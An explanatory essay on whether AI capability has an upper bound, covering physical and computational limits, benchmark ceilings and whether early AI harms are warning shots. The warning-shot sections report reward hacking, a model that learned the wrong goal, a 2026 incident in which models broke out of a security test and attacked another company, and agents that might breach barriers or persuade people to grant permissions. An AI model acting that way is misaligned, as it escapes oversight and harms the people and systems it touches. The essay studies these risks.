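# Whether AI capability has an upper bound, and whether early harms such as cyberattacks warn of larger risks

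## What the two questions mean and how they connect

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, "capability" means the tasks a system can perform and how well it can perform them. Capability has risen quickly in recent years, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether physics, mathematics, money or law will stop AI systems from far surpassing the best human experts. They also disagree about what to conclude from the harm AI has done so far, which is limited and of which cyberattacks are the most discussed part. Some experts take this harm as evidence of much worse to come, while others think it is a fair sample of what AI can do. The two questions are connected because how much people can learn from a small harm depends on how much more capable AI can become.

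### Models, training and agents

The systems at issue are general-purpose, so the same program writes prose and computer code, solves mathematical problems and interprets images. Its core is a neural network, called the model, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) to turn an input into an output. The model gets its skills from training, not from rules written by hand. During training, developers show it enormous numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

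The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, image and sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, where they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. If a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming, the reward can depend on correctness alone, so the model needs no human example of the solution.

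A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a machine on which it can run code, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. This matters a good deal for harm because an agent can run a malicious program itself, whereas a chatbot can only write one for a person to run.

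Bengio and colleagues include the words "in specific conditions" in their definition of capabilities. The conditions matter because the same model can solve harder problems if it gets more computing time for each answer, or better tools. A failed test may mean only that the testers had not found the right set-up, so it is hard to prove that a model cannot do something dangerous. Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do, and from permission, which is what its operators authorise. A model might be able to break into a bank's network but never do it, because its training makes it refuse or because nobody has given it a connection.

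### Four kinds of upper bound

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains an early agreed position on how far AI capability can rise. Under principle 19, the Capability Caution Principle, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. AI researchers and business leaders produced the 23 principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and more than 5,000 people have signed them.

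People endorsed the principle for quite different reasons. Conn (2017) interviewed several experts about it for *How Smart Can AI Get?* and read it more strongly, as saying that until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, it is safer to assume no upper limit. The principle's wording does not go that far, and "no limit" is itself a strong assumption about limits. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the strong reading by comparison with cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case. He reasoned that if AI turned out weaker than feared, "we will still be in great shape".

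Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle but thought it hinted at an imminent danger from superhuman AI, and so distracted from job losses and from terrorists who might use an AI system to kill. Guruduth Banavar of IBM Research supported it because he wanted no artificial limits on how advanced AI could become, which is close to the opposite of a safety argument. So they agreed about the state of knowledge, but not about what to do in response.

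The phrase "upper limits" also runs together several things that behave differently.

Physics and mathematics set some limits that no amount of money or ingenuity can change. No signal travels faster than light, and a computer of a given size and energy supply can perform only so many operations a second. Some problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop, have no general method of solution.

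A task can have its own upper limit on performance. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superhuman machine could do no better. In chess, the best humans turned out to be far from the best possible play, and programs have outplayed all of them for about two decades. A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. It can be zero or very large, and nobody can judge its size from how clever the human champions seem.

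Resources limit AI capability at any given time, but that limit can change. Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, data and money, all of which are in limited supply each year. Bengio and colleagues point out that if revenue disappoints and companies cut spending, growth in computing power would slow, creating what they call a "potential ceiling" on progress. Developers could still raise capability through better methods, and the ceiling would rise if spending recovered.

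Finally, governments or companies could deliberately cap how capable AI systems may become, by law or by agreement, though the cap would last only as long as somebody enforced it. In 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Nature sets limits, so AI capability has an upper bound, and almost nobody disputes this. The bound is reassuring only if it lies near human level. That is a much stronger claim, and sceptics sometimes treat it as if it followed from the first. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), grants that intelligence is not a single quantity, that more hardware will not always increase it, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks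 and plateaus. But it argues that none of this means AI will "conveniently hit a wall close to the human capability range". Human intelligence also has many limitations, yet it enabled people to reach the Moon, which is far beyond what chimpanzees can do.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compares a stall in AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The comparison supports the same point, perhaps unintentionally, because it shows that a technology can stall for decades and still be well ahead of the biological original. Passenger aircraft are still far faster than any bird. Nor was their plateau a physical limit, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, but airlines could not make a general business of it.

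The argument gives a good reason not to expect AI capability to stop near human level by coincidence, but something could still cause it to stop there. The most likely cause is the training data. Models learn first from what people have written, and a system that could only imitate its sources might get stuck near the best of them. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers weakens this worry in mathematics and programming, but it helps less with work that is hard to grade, such as choosing a research direction or judging a policy. AI may well end up far above human level in some fields and near it in others, at least for a time.

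### What a warning shot warns of

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* explains the term as a dangerous event that sparks concern about advanced AI and may inspire strong measures. Some writers count any AI-caused event that raises concern, while others reserve the term for disasters such as mass death. If an AI system tries to escape its safeguards and its operators catch it before it does any damage, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It counts as a warning shot only in the broad sense. The broad sense is more useful for judging risk, because an investigator who ignores near misses discards most of the early evidence.

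Defining a warning shot by the concern it arouses can mislead, because a frightening event may be weak evidence of a larger danger and strong evidence may pass almost unnoticed. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that favours an immediate halt to frontier development, gives a plausible account of why so many people are still waiting for one. In its account, the harms from present systems are small and those that some researchers expect from future systems are enormous, so argument alone leaves many people unmoved.

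What the event is evidence *of* is often left vague, and it can be any of three things.

An early harm may be misuse, where a person directs an AI system to do harm and the system complies, as when a criminal has an agent break into a company's network. Such an event provides information about what the model can do and who wants to use it that way, but little about how the model would behave with an honest user.

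An AI system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or uses means its developers did not intend. This can happen without anyone intending harm. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, one that fitted every training example. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Getting a high score by unintended means like this is called reward hacking.

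The cause may instead be weak oversight, meaning the developers failed to contain the system, monitor it, or stop it in time. That failure would be the organisation's fault whatever the model's goals were.

A single event can involve more than one of these. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The immediate harm was limited, but experts quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) saw the incident as a sign of both uncontrolled behaviour and poor containment. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Screening customers does not correct a misaligned model, and a malicious customer can still misuse a model that obeys perfectly. People may also fail to blame AI development for a harm it made possible. In the LessWrong post's example, public anger over armed police robots might fall only on the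 manufacturers and police departments.

### How the two questions connect

If the ceiling on capability is low and AI systems never get much beyond a skilled professional, the harms recorded so far may be close to the worst that one system can do. Any further growth in risk would come from people running many copies at once, and experience with human criminals and careless employees would remain a usable guide.

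If AI capability has a high upper bound, the harms so far have all come from systems at the low end of the range, so their modest size is a poor guide to the size of later ones. If anything carries over to more capable systems, it is the pattern of who tried to misuse the system, which unintended means it used, and how long the developers took to notice.

Both sides tend to neglect a further case, in which capability is high but something else limits the harm. The worst harm an AI system can do is roughly the smaller of what its capability would allow and what its circumstances allow. Bengio and colleagues list three features of the circumstances that bear on loss of control: the importance of the systems the AI deals with (an electricity grid, say, or a shop's returns desk), its access to resources such as the internet and cloud computers, and the actions it has permission to take. Propensity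 also matters, because a capable system with no tendency to do harm does none unless somebody directs it to. In biology, a would-be attacker may still need materials and a laboratory. In computer security, defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them.

If limits on access and permissions are keeping harm low, recorded harm can stay flat for years while capability rises, then jump when an operator connects a strong model to something important. Operators have a commercial incentive to loosen these limits, which cost money and slow the work. Greater capability can also lead to greater access. A sufficiently capable agent may find a flaw in a barrier and gain access nobody gave it, and it might persuade people to grant it permissions. So the limits are reassuring only to the extent that they would hold against the system they are meant to restrain.

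A short record of limited harms is consistent with all three cases. Anyone drawing a conclusion from it, whether alarming or reassuring, also needs separate evidence about the ceiling on AI capability and about the circumstances.

As of December 2026, the strongest models have surpassed the best human experts on some problems whose answers a computer can check. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of code that independent mathematicians then verified by machine. Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from the research institute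 Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

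## Limits from physics and the theory of computation

Several physical limits on computation have exact formulas, so we can calculate how far today's computers and human brains are from them. The gaps are enormous, but they are weaker evidence about capability than they seem.

### Energy, speed and memory

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The minimum for each bit (a single 0 or 1) is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of the machine into one. The laws of physics never merge two states completely, so the lost distinction ends up as random motion in the surrounding molecules. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports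 that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. The mathematician John von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must use this much energy, but Seth Lloyd of MIT recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that he was wrong. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information and so have no minimum heat output. Engineers have built superconducting circuits that dissipate less than Landauer's figure, but Markov reports that they run at about four degrees above absolute zero and apparently fail to scale up. The bound still applies to ordinary chips, which constantly erase bits.

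Energy limits speed as well. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Lloyd applied the formula to one kilogram of matter, whose total energy (by E = mc²) is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly.

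Nobody is going to build that computer, because it would have to convert its whole mass into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees. Lloyd calculates that correcting its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. For a kilogram of matter in its ordinary state, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This estimate is more useful, although it still assumes that engineers could make nearly every atom compute.

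Physics also limits memory. Under a bound named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and Lloyd's estimate for a litre of hot radiation with the same energy is about 2 × 10³¹ bits. The human brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells. If each connection stores a few bits, even Lloyd's estimate is at least 10¹⁵ times the brain's memory.

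### The brain and current chips

The brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's minimum, that is enough power for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) reviewed several ways to estimate how much computing the brain does. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (a chip's basic arithmetic steps) a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ a second at under 10%.

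Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. A single chip matches Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain but uses 35 times the brain's power. Each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. That overstates the inefficiency, because one multiplication erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, which is only a guess at the order of magnitude, the chip still uses more than 200,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient, but by a far smaller factor. Much of the energy goes to moving data. Markov reported in 2014 that 50 to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips only boosted signals along wires.

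These comparisons leave out most of what determines capability. Floating-point operations, bit erasures and nerve impulses are not equivalent, and counting operations ignores how quickly a machine can fetch data from memory. The largest omission is the quality of the method, which cannot be predicted from a machine's physics. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at grandmaster strength while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

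Even if evolution has already made the brain about as efficient as physics permits, the brain has only 20 watts and the volume of a skull to work with. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. Nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second at best, and light in an optical fibre is about two million times faster. Raye remarks in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* on how close evolution may have come to the physical limits, but he also thinks there is a great deal of room above human intelligence.

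The limits engineers meet in practice depend on current technology and are much closer than the ultimate ones. Forecasts based on these practical limits have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. A standard formula for the blurring of light implied that chip makers using a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Markov describes how they got down to 14, partly by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out right. The industry expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz, but heat kept them at 3 to 4.

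### Problems with no general solution

Even a computer with unlimited time and memory could not solve some problems. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose such a decider existed. A programmer could then write a new program that runs the decider on the new program's own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The answer is wrong in both cases, so the decider cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

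Wolpert, in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems*, proved that no physical computer can correctly carry out every computational task about the universe, and that none can reliably predict the future of every system outside itself. In practice, chaos limits prediction well before these results do.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians escape limits of this kind, because they can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. Most logicians reject the argument. It works only if mathematicians know that their own reasoning contains no contradiction, and they don't know that. As far as anyone knows, a computer could simulate the physical processes in the brain. If so, people cannot solve uncomputable problems either.

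Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for *every* program, but engineers regularly prove facts about particular programs, especially ones they wrote with proof in mind. The theorem therefore doesn't support Raye's inference that one superintelligence could work out what another will do only by simulating it. Proving facts about neural networks is harder. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist at Illinois Tech, observes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, that people mostly have to study such networks through their inputs and outputs. That limitation comes from how developers make neural networks, not from Turing's proof.

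### Hard in the worst case

A computer could solve many useful problems by trying every possibility if there were not far too many to try. The standard example is 3-SAT, where the task is to find out whether any setting of n on/off switches obeys every rule in a list. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and at least one of those switches must be in its named position. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings.

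Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if some algorithm solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n². A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. 3-SAT is one example. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly and correctly on every input.

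Raye counts this among the limits on any intelligence, and if P and NP do differ, he is right that no reasoner can avoid it. But the limit only rules out fast algorithms that work on every input. Any fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would fail on some inputs, but those could be rare and of no interest to anybody. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, is NP-hard. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a circuit layout and proved that no shorter one exists. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest route, since one that is 1% longer would save it nearly as much fuel. Fortnow tells his students that NP-completeness, once a reason to give up on a problem, is now a reason to try other approaches.

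For some problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a good approximation. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) listed among 372 major open problems that the company's AI had solved. The proof has a consequence for vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of points, and the proof implies that if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee a ratio clearly below two. This result still applies only to the worst case. Cryptography is a more serious limit because designers of codes look for problems that are hard on *typical* inputs, and that hardness may well stop a superintelligence from achieving a goal.

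If P ≠ NP, the practical loss outside cryptography looks small. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wrote that he was running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, most computer scientists who worked on 3-SAT also thought they knew roughly how hard its worst cases are. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps. There are faster methods, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ. For 100 switches, that is around 10²¹ steps instead of 10³⁰, but the time still grows by a fixed factor with each added switch.

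In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no algorithm for 3-SAT can avoid exponential growth in running time. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on its hardest inputs. A strong version adds that the saving over 2ⁿ shrinks to nothing as the rules get longer. Researchers have used the two hypotheses to argue that the known algorithms for hundreds of other problems are about as fast as possible. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be sure of assumptions such as the strong version, but he thought a disproof unlikely in the near future.

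AI systems at two companies refuted both hypotheses within days of each other. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. OpenAI dated its own preprint 17 October and announced the result on the 26th, and Anthropic published soon afterwards. Each company had its result checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line. The new algorithms count the solutions in about 2^(C·n·log log n/√log n) steps, where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below Impagliazzo and Paturi's cn for any positive c.

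OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand the proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (China Science Daily) that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable and that the group rewrote it before release. Others soon produced simpler proofs.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the main idea of OpenAI's method with a dial. If the switches fell into two groups, with no rule involving both, a computer could count the solutions for each group and multiply. Hard puzzles don't split like this, so the algorithm defines a family of altered puzzles, one for each position T of the dial. At T = 0 the puzzle is the original. At certain other positions, some rules apply to different switches and the puzzle splits almost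 completely, which makes the solutions easy to count. The count varies with T along a smooth curve (a polynomial), so a few of these easy counts determine the whole curve, including the value at T = 0.

Their smallest example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". As the dial turns, switch 3 gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule, and the count follows the line 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into one part with three solutions and another with one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so following the line back to T = 0 gives 5, the number of solutions to the original puzzle.

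None of this makes 3-SAT any easier in practice. A subexponential algorithm can still be too slow to be useful. Suppose an algorithm took 2^(n/log n) steps, with the logarithm to base 2 (a simpler formula than the bound the companies proved). For n = 1,000, the logarithm is about 10, so the algorithm would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 10³⁰. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take some 40,000 years.

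The real algorithms are much worse at any practical size. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant C in the general bound were 3, the method would beat trying every setting only beyond about 10¹²⁶ switches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Szeider showed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Anthropic's version does little better. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, lowered the point at which it overtakes the best existing methods in a favourable case from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules to about 2⁴²⁰. He also proved that no algorithm of the same general design can gain on 3-SAT as a whole below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. Fortnow expects that no variant will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

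P versus NP remains open. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) gives no faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). It does give faster algorithms for some other problems, such as vertex cover (*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, 2026). Many of the results that relied on ETH also follow, almost unchanged, from a weaker conjecture made in 1990 (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026). It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability in, say, 2^(n^0.99) steps, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it.

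So AI has removed a limit that experts had relied on for 27 years, but with no practical gain. The episode is a good reason to distrust unproved limits, including the conjecture that P and NP differ. Turing's theorem is not at risk in the same way, because it has a proof.

### A formal maximum for intelligence

Bounds on computing are not bounds on intelligence, since a fast computer can run a stupid program. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define a scale for intelligence itself. They considered an agent π that takes actions in an environment μ and receives observations and rewards in return. The agent's score is

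Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

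The weights add up to no more than 1, so no score can exceed 1 and there is a best possible agent. Hutter had already described this agent and named it AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computable agent reaches this maximum, because choosing the best action exactly would require knowing which programs never produce an output, a version of the problem Turing proved no program can solve. In principle, a computable agent could come as close as anyone likes by using a long enough table of AIXI's actions, but nobody has a way to work out that table.

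The measure has drawn serious objections. The length of a program depends on the programming language, which the definition doesn't specify. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of language can change the ranking of agents almost arbitrarily, and they called the measure "entirely subjective". The measure also ignores computing time, so an agent that needs a billion years for each decision scores as well as one that answers at once. An average over all computable environments, most of which are nothing like the real world, may not match what people mean by intelligence. Nobody can calculate a human's score, so even someone who accepts the definition can't say how far humans are below the maximum.

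AI capability has an upper limit, but nothing in physics or the theory of computation puts that limit near human level. The physical limits are many orders of magnitude above both the brain and current chips, and the mathematical limits apply equally to people and machines.

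## Tasks on which more intelligence stops helping

Physics allows for intelligence far above the human level, but on some jobs the extra intelligence may help little. People already do some jobs almost as well as they can be done. Other jobs depend on events that nobody can foresee, or on experiments and construction that take years however well planned. A far more intelligent system might do such jobs only slightly better or sooner than a good human team.

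### Perfect play

Checkers (draughts) has a known ceiling. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved, in *Checkers Is Solved*, that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one. The team worked out the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. They could skip most other positions because proving a draw required only one good enough reply to each move an opponent might make.

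No future system can beat a program that plays this way. Marion Tinsley, who dominated checkers from the 1950s to the 1990s, lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years, so there was also little room to improve on the best human.

Nobody has solved chess, so its headroom has to be estimated. Chess players have Elo ratings, which turn a difference in strength into an expected score. If one player is rated D points below another, the weaker player should average 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points a game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any human has reached, is 2882. Against a program rated 3500 he should expect about three points from 100 games, or half a dozen draws and no wins. (This is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.)

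The novelist Hugh Howey points out in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?* that improvement in the best chess programs has slowed at ratings somewhere above 3500, and he suspects that intelligence in general levels off in the same way. But chess ratings would flatten near perfect play however intelligent the players became. A program that draws 90% of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest scores 45%, which the Elo formula converts to a rating only 35 points below its opponent's. The levelling-off may well mean that the programs are approaching perfect play, and it happened only after they were rated several hundred points above every human.

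Go left more room for improvement beyond the best human players than most professionals had imagined. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. The following year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Even so, the best programs were not close to perfect. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program, using a trick that another program had discovered. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board, and the program did not respond to a danger that a moderately skilled human player would see.

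Tinsley and Carlsen both dominated their human rivals, but Tinsley was close to perfect play in checkers, while Carlsen is far from it in chess. Pelrine's Go games showed that a system can be far above human level on average and still fall below it in some situations within the same task.

### What a score of 100% means

Tests of AI have ceilings too, and AI systems now reach them within months. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes its latest set, which are small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then win in as few moves as possible.

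The score compares the number of moves an AI system makes with the number people make the first time they play the same game. A system that matches human efficiency gets 100%, the highest possible total. In March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best AI systems scored below 1%.

By September, ARC-AGI-3 was close to useless for ranking the best models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets long. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. It also needed the adapter,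 according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC Prize gave its score on the standard set-up as 70.3%, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

In July, OpenAI had already found how much the set-up matters for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model got beyond the first level on the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

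A perfect score also doesn't show how far a model exceeds the level needed to earn it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and a model twice as efficient would still get 100%. To find out how much room for improvement remains, researchers would need harder games or an uncapped score.

A perfect score can also overstate a model's ability. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can have a model create and solve millions of puzzles like those in a test, then train it on the solutions, until nothing in the test is new to it. The foundation thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, whose reasoning used the tests' numbering system for colours although the question didn't include it. The new games are private and differ more from the published examples, which makes the problem less likely but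 doesn't rule it out.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, takes a middle position that seems right. He calls the result impressive and a genuine advance, but not proof of general intelligence. He expects the model to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended work.

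### Easy questions the best models still miss

The opposite approach to testing is to look for easy questions that AI gets wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google did this in *Humanity's First Exam*, with 544 questions on tasks such as counting objects, reading a chart and following an arrow. In one, the AI is shown several coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

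The researchers wrote each original question so that at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They kept a question only if at least three out of four people answered it correctly without a calculator or the internet. Each surviving question has three close variants, for example with different names or a rearranged picture, making 136 families of four questions.

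The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly when asked each one once. The researchers then applied a much stricter standard. A model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five passed an average of 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on other tests, passed 73.7%.

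Much of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are random, it gives 16 correct answers in a row only 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, so random errors would have left it at about 70%. It did much better because it got about a dozen questions wrong almost every time and the others right almost every time.

The models' errors are also in areas where people seldom have trouble. Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models tended to do better on the categories of question that people found harder. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

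More thinking time helped in some categories and hardly at all in others. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on questions about pictures. If a model hasn't seen that one key on a ring is partly hiding another, it can still miscount the keys however long it reasons.

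On a single try, the best models scored higher than the human testers, who got 90.8% of the retained original questions right, so the results don't show that the best models remain below human level on simple tasks. The testers didn't have to be right 16 times in a row, and they would surely have made mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions because models failed them, so the failure rates don't apply to everyday use. The exam is good evidence that AI capability is uneven, but it gives no reason to think the gaps are permanent, since counting mugs has a correct answer that people regularly reach.

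Tests made up of questions with one right answer can't detect some of the unevenness in AI capability. Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in detail, found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. More of the intelligence that these tests measure may do little to help a user whose request the model misunderstands.

### Futures nobody can predict

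Some tasks are hard for everyone because the information needed to do them isn't available. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, makes this argument using chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so every forecast of a chaotic system eventually fails, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is.

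A short calculation shows how soon. Suppose the forecaster's initial error is δ₀ and grows as δ₀e^(λt), where λ is a constant of the system and t is time. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, that happens at time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Progress is slow because a forecast's useful life grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. An error takes (ln 2)/λ to double. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds (ln 1000)/λ to the forecast's useful life, which is just under ten doubling times because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. A millionfold improvement adds only about 20 doubling times. If errors in a system double every hour, an instrument a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by about ten hours.

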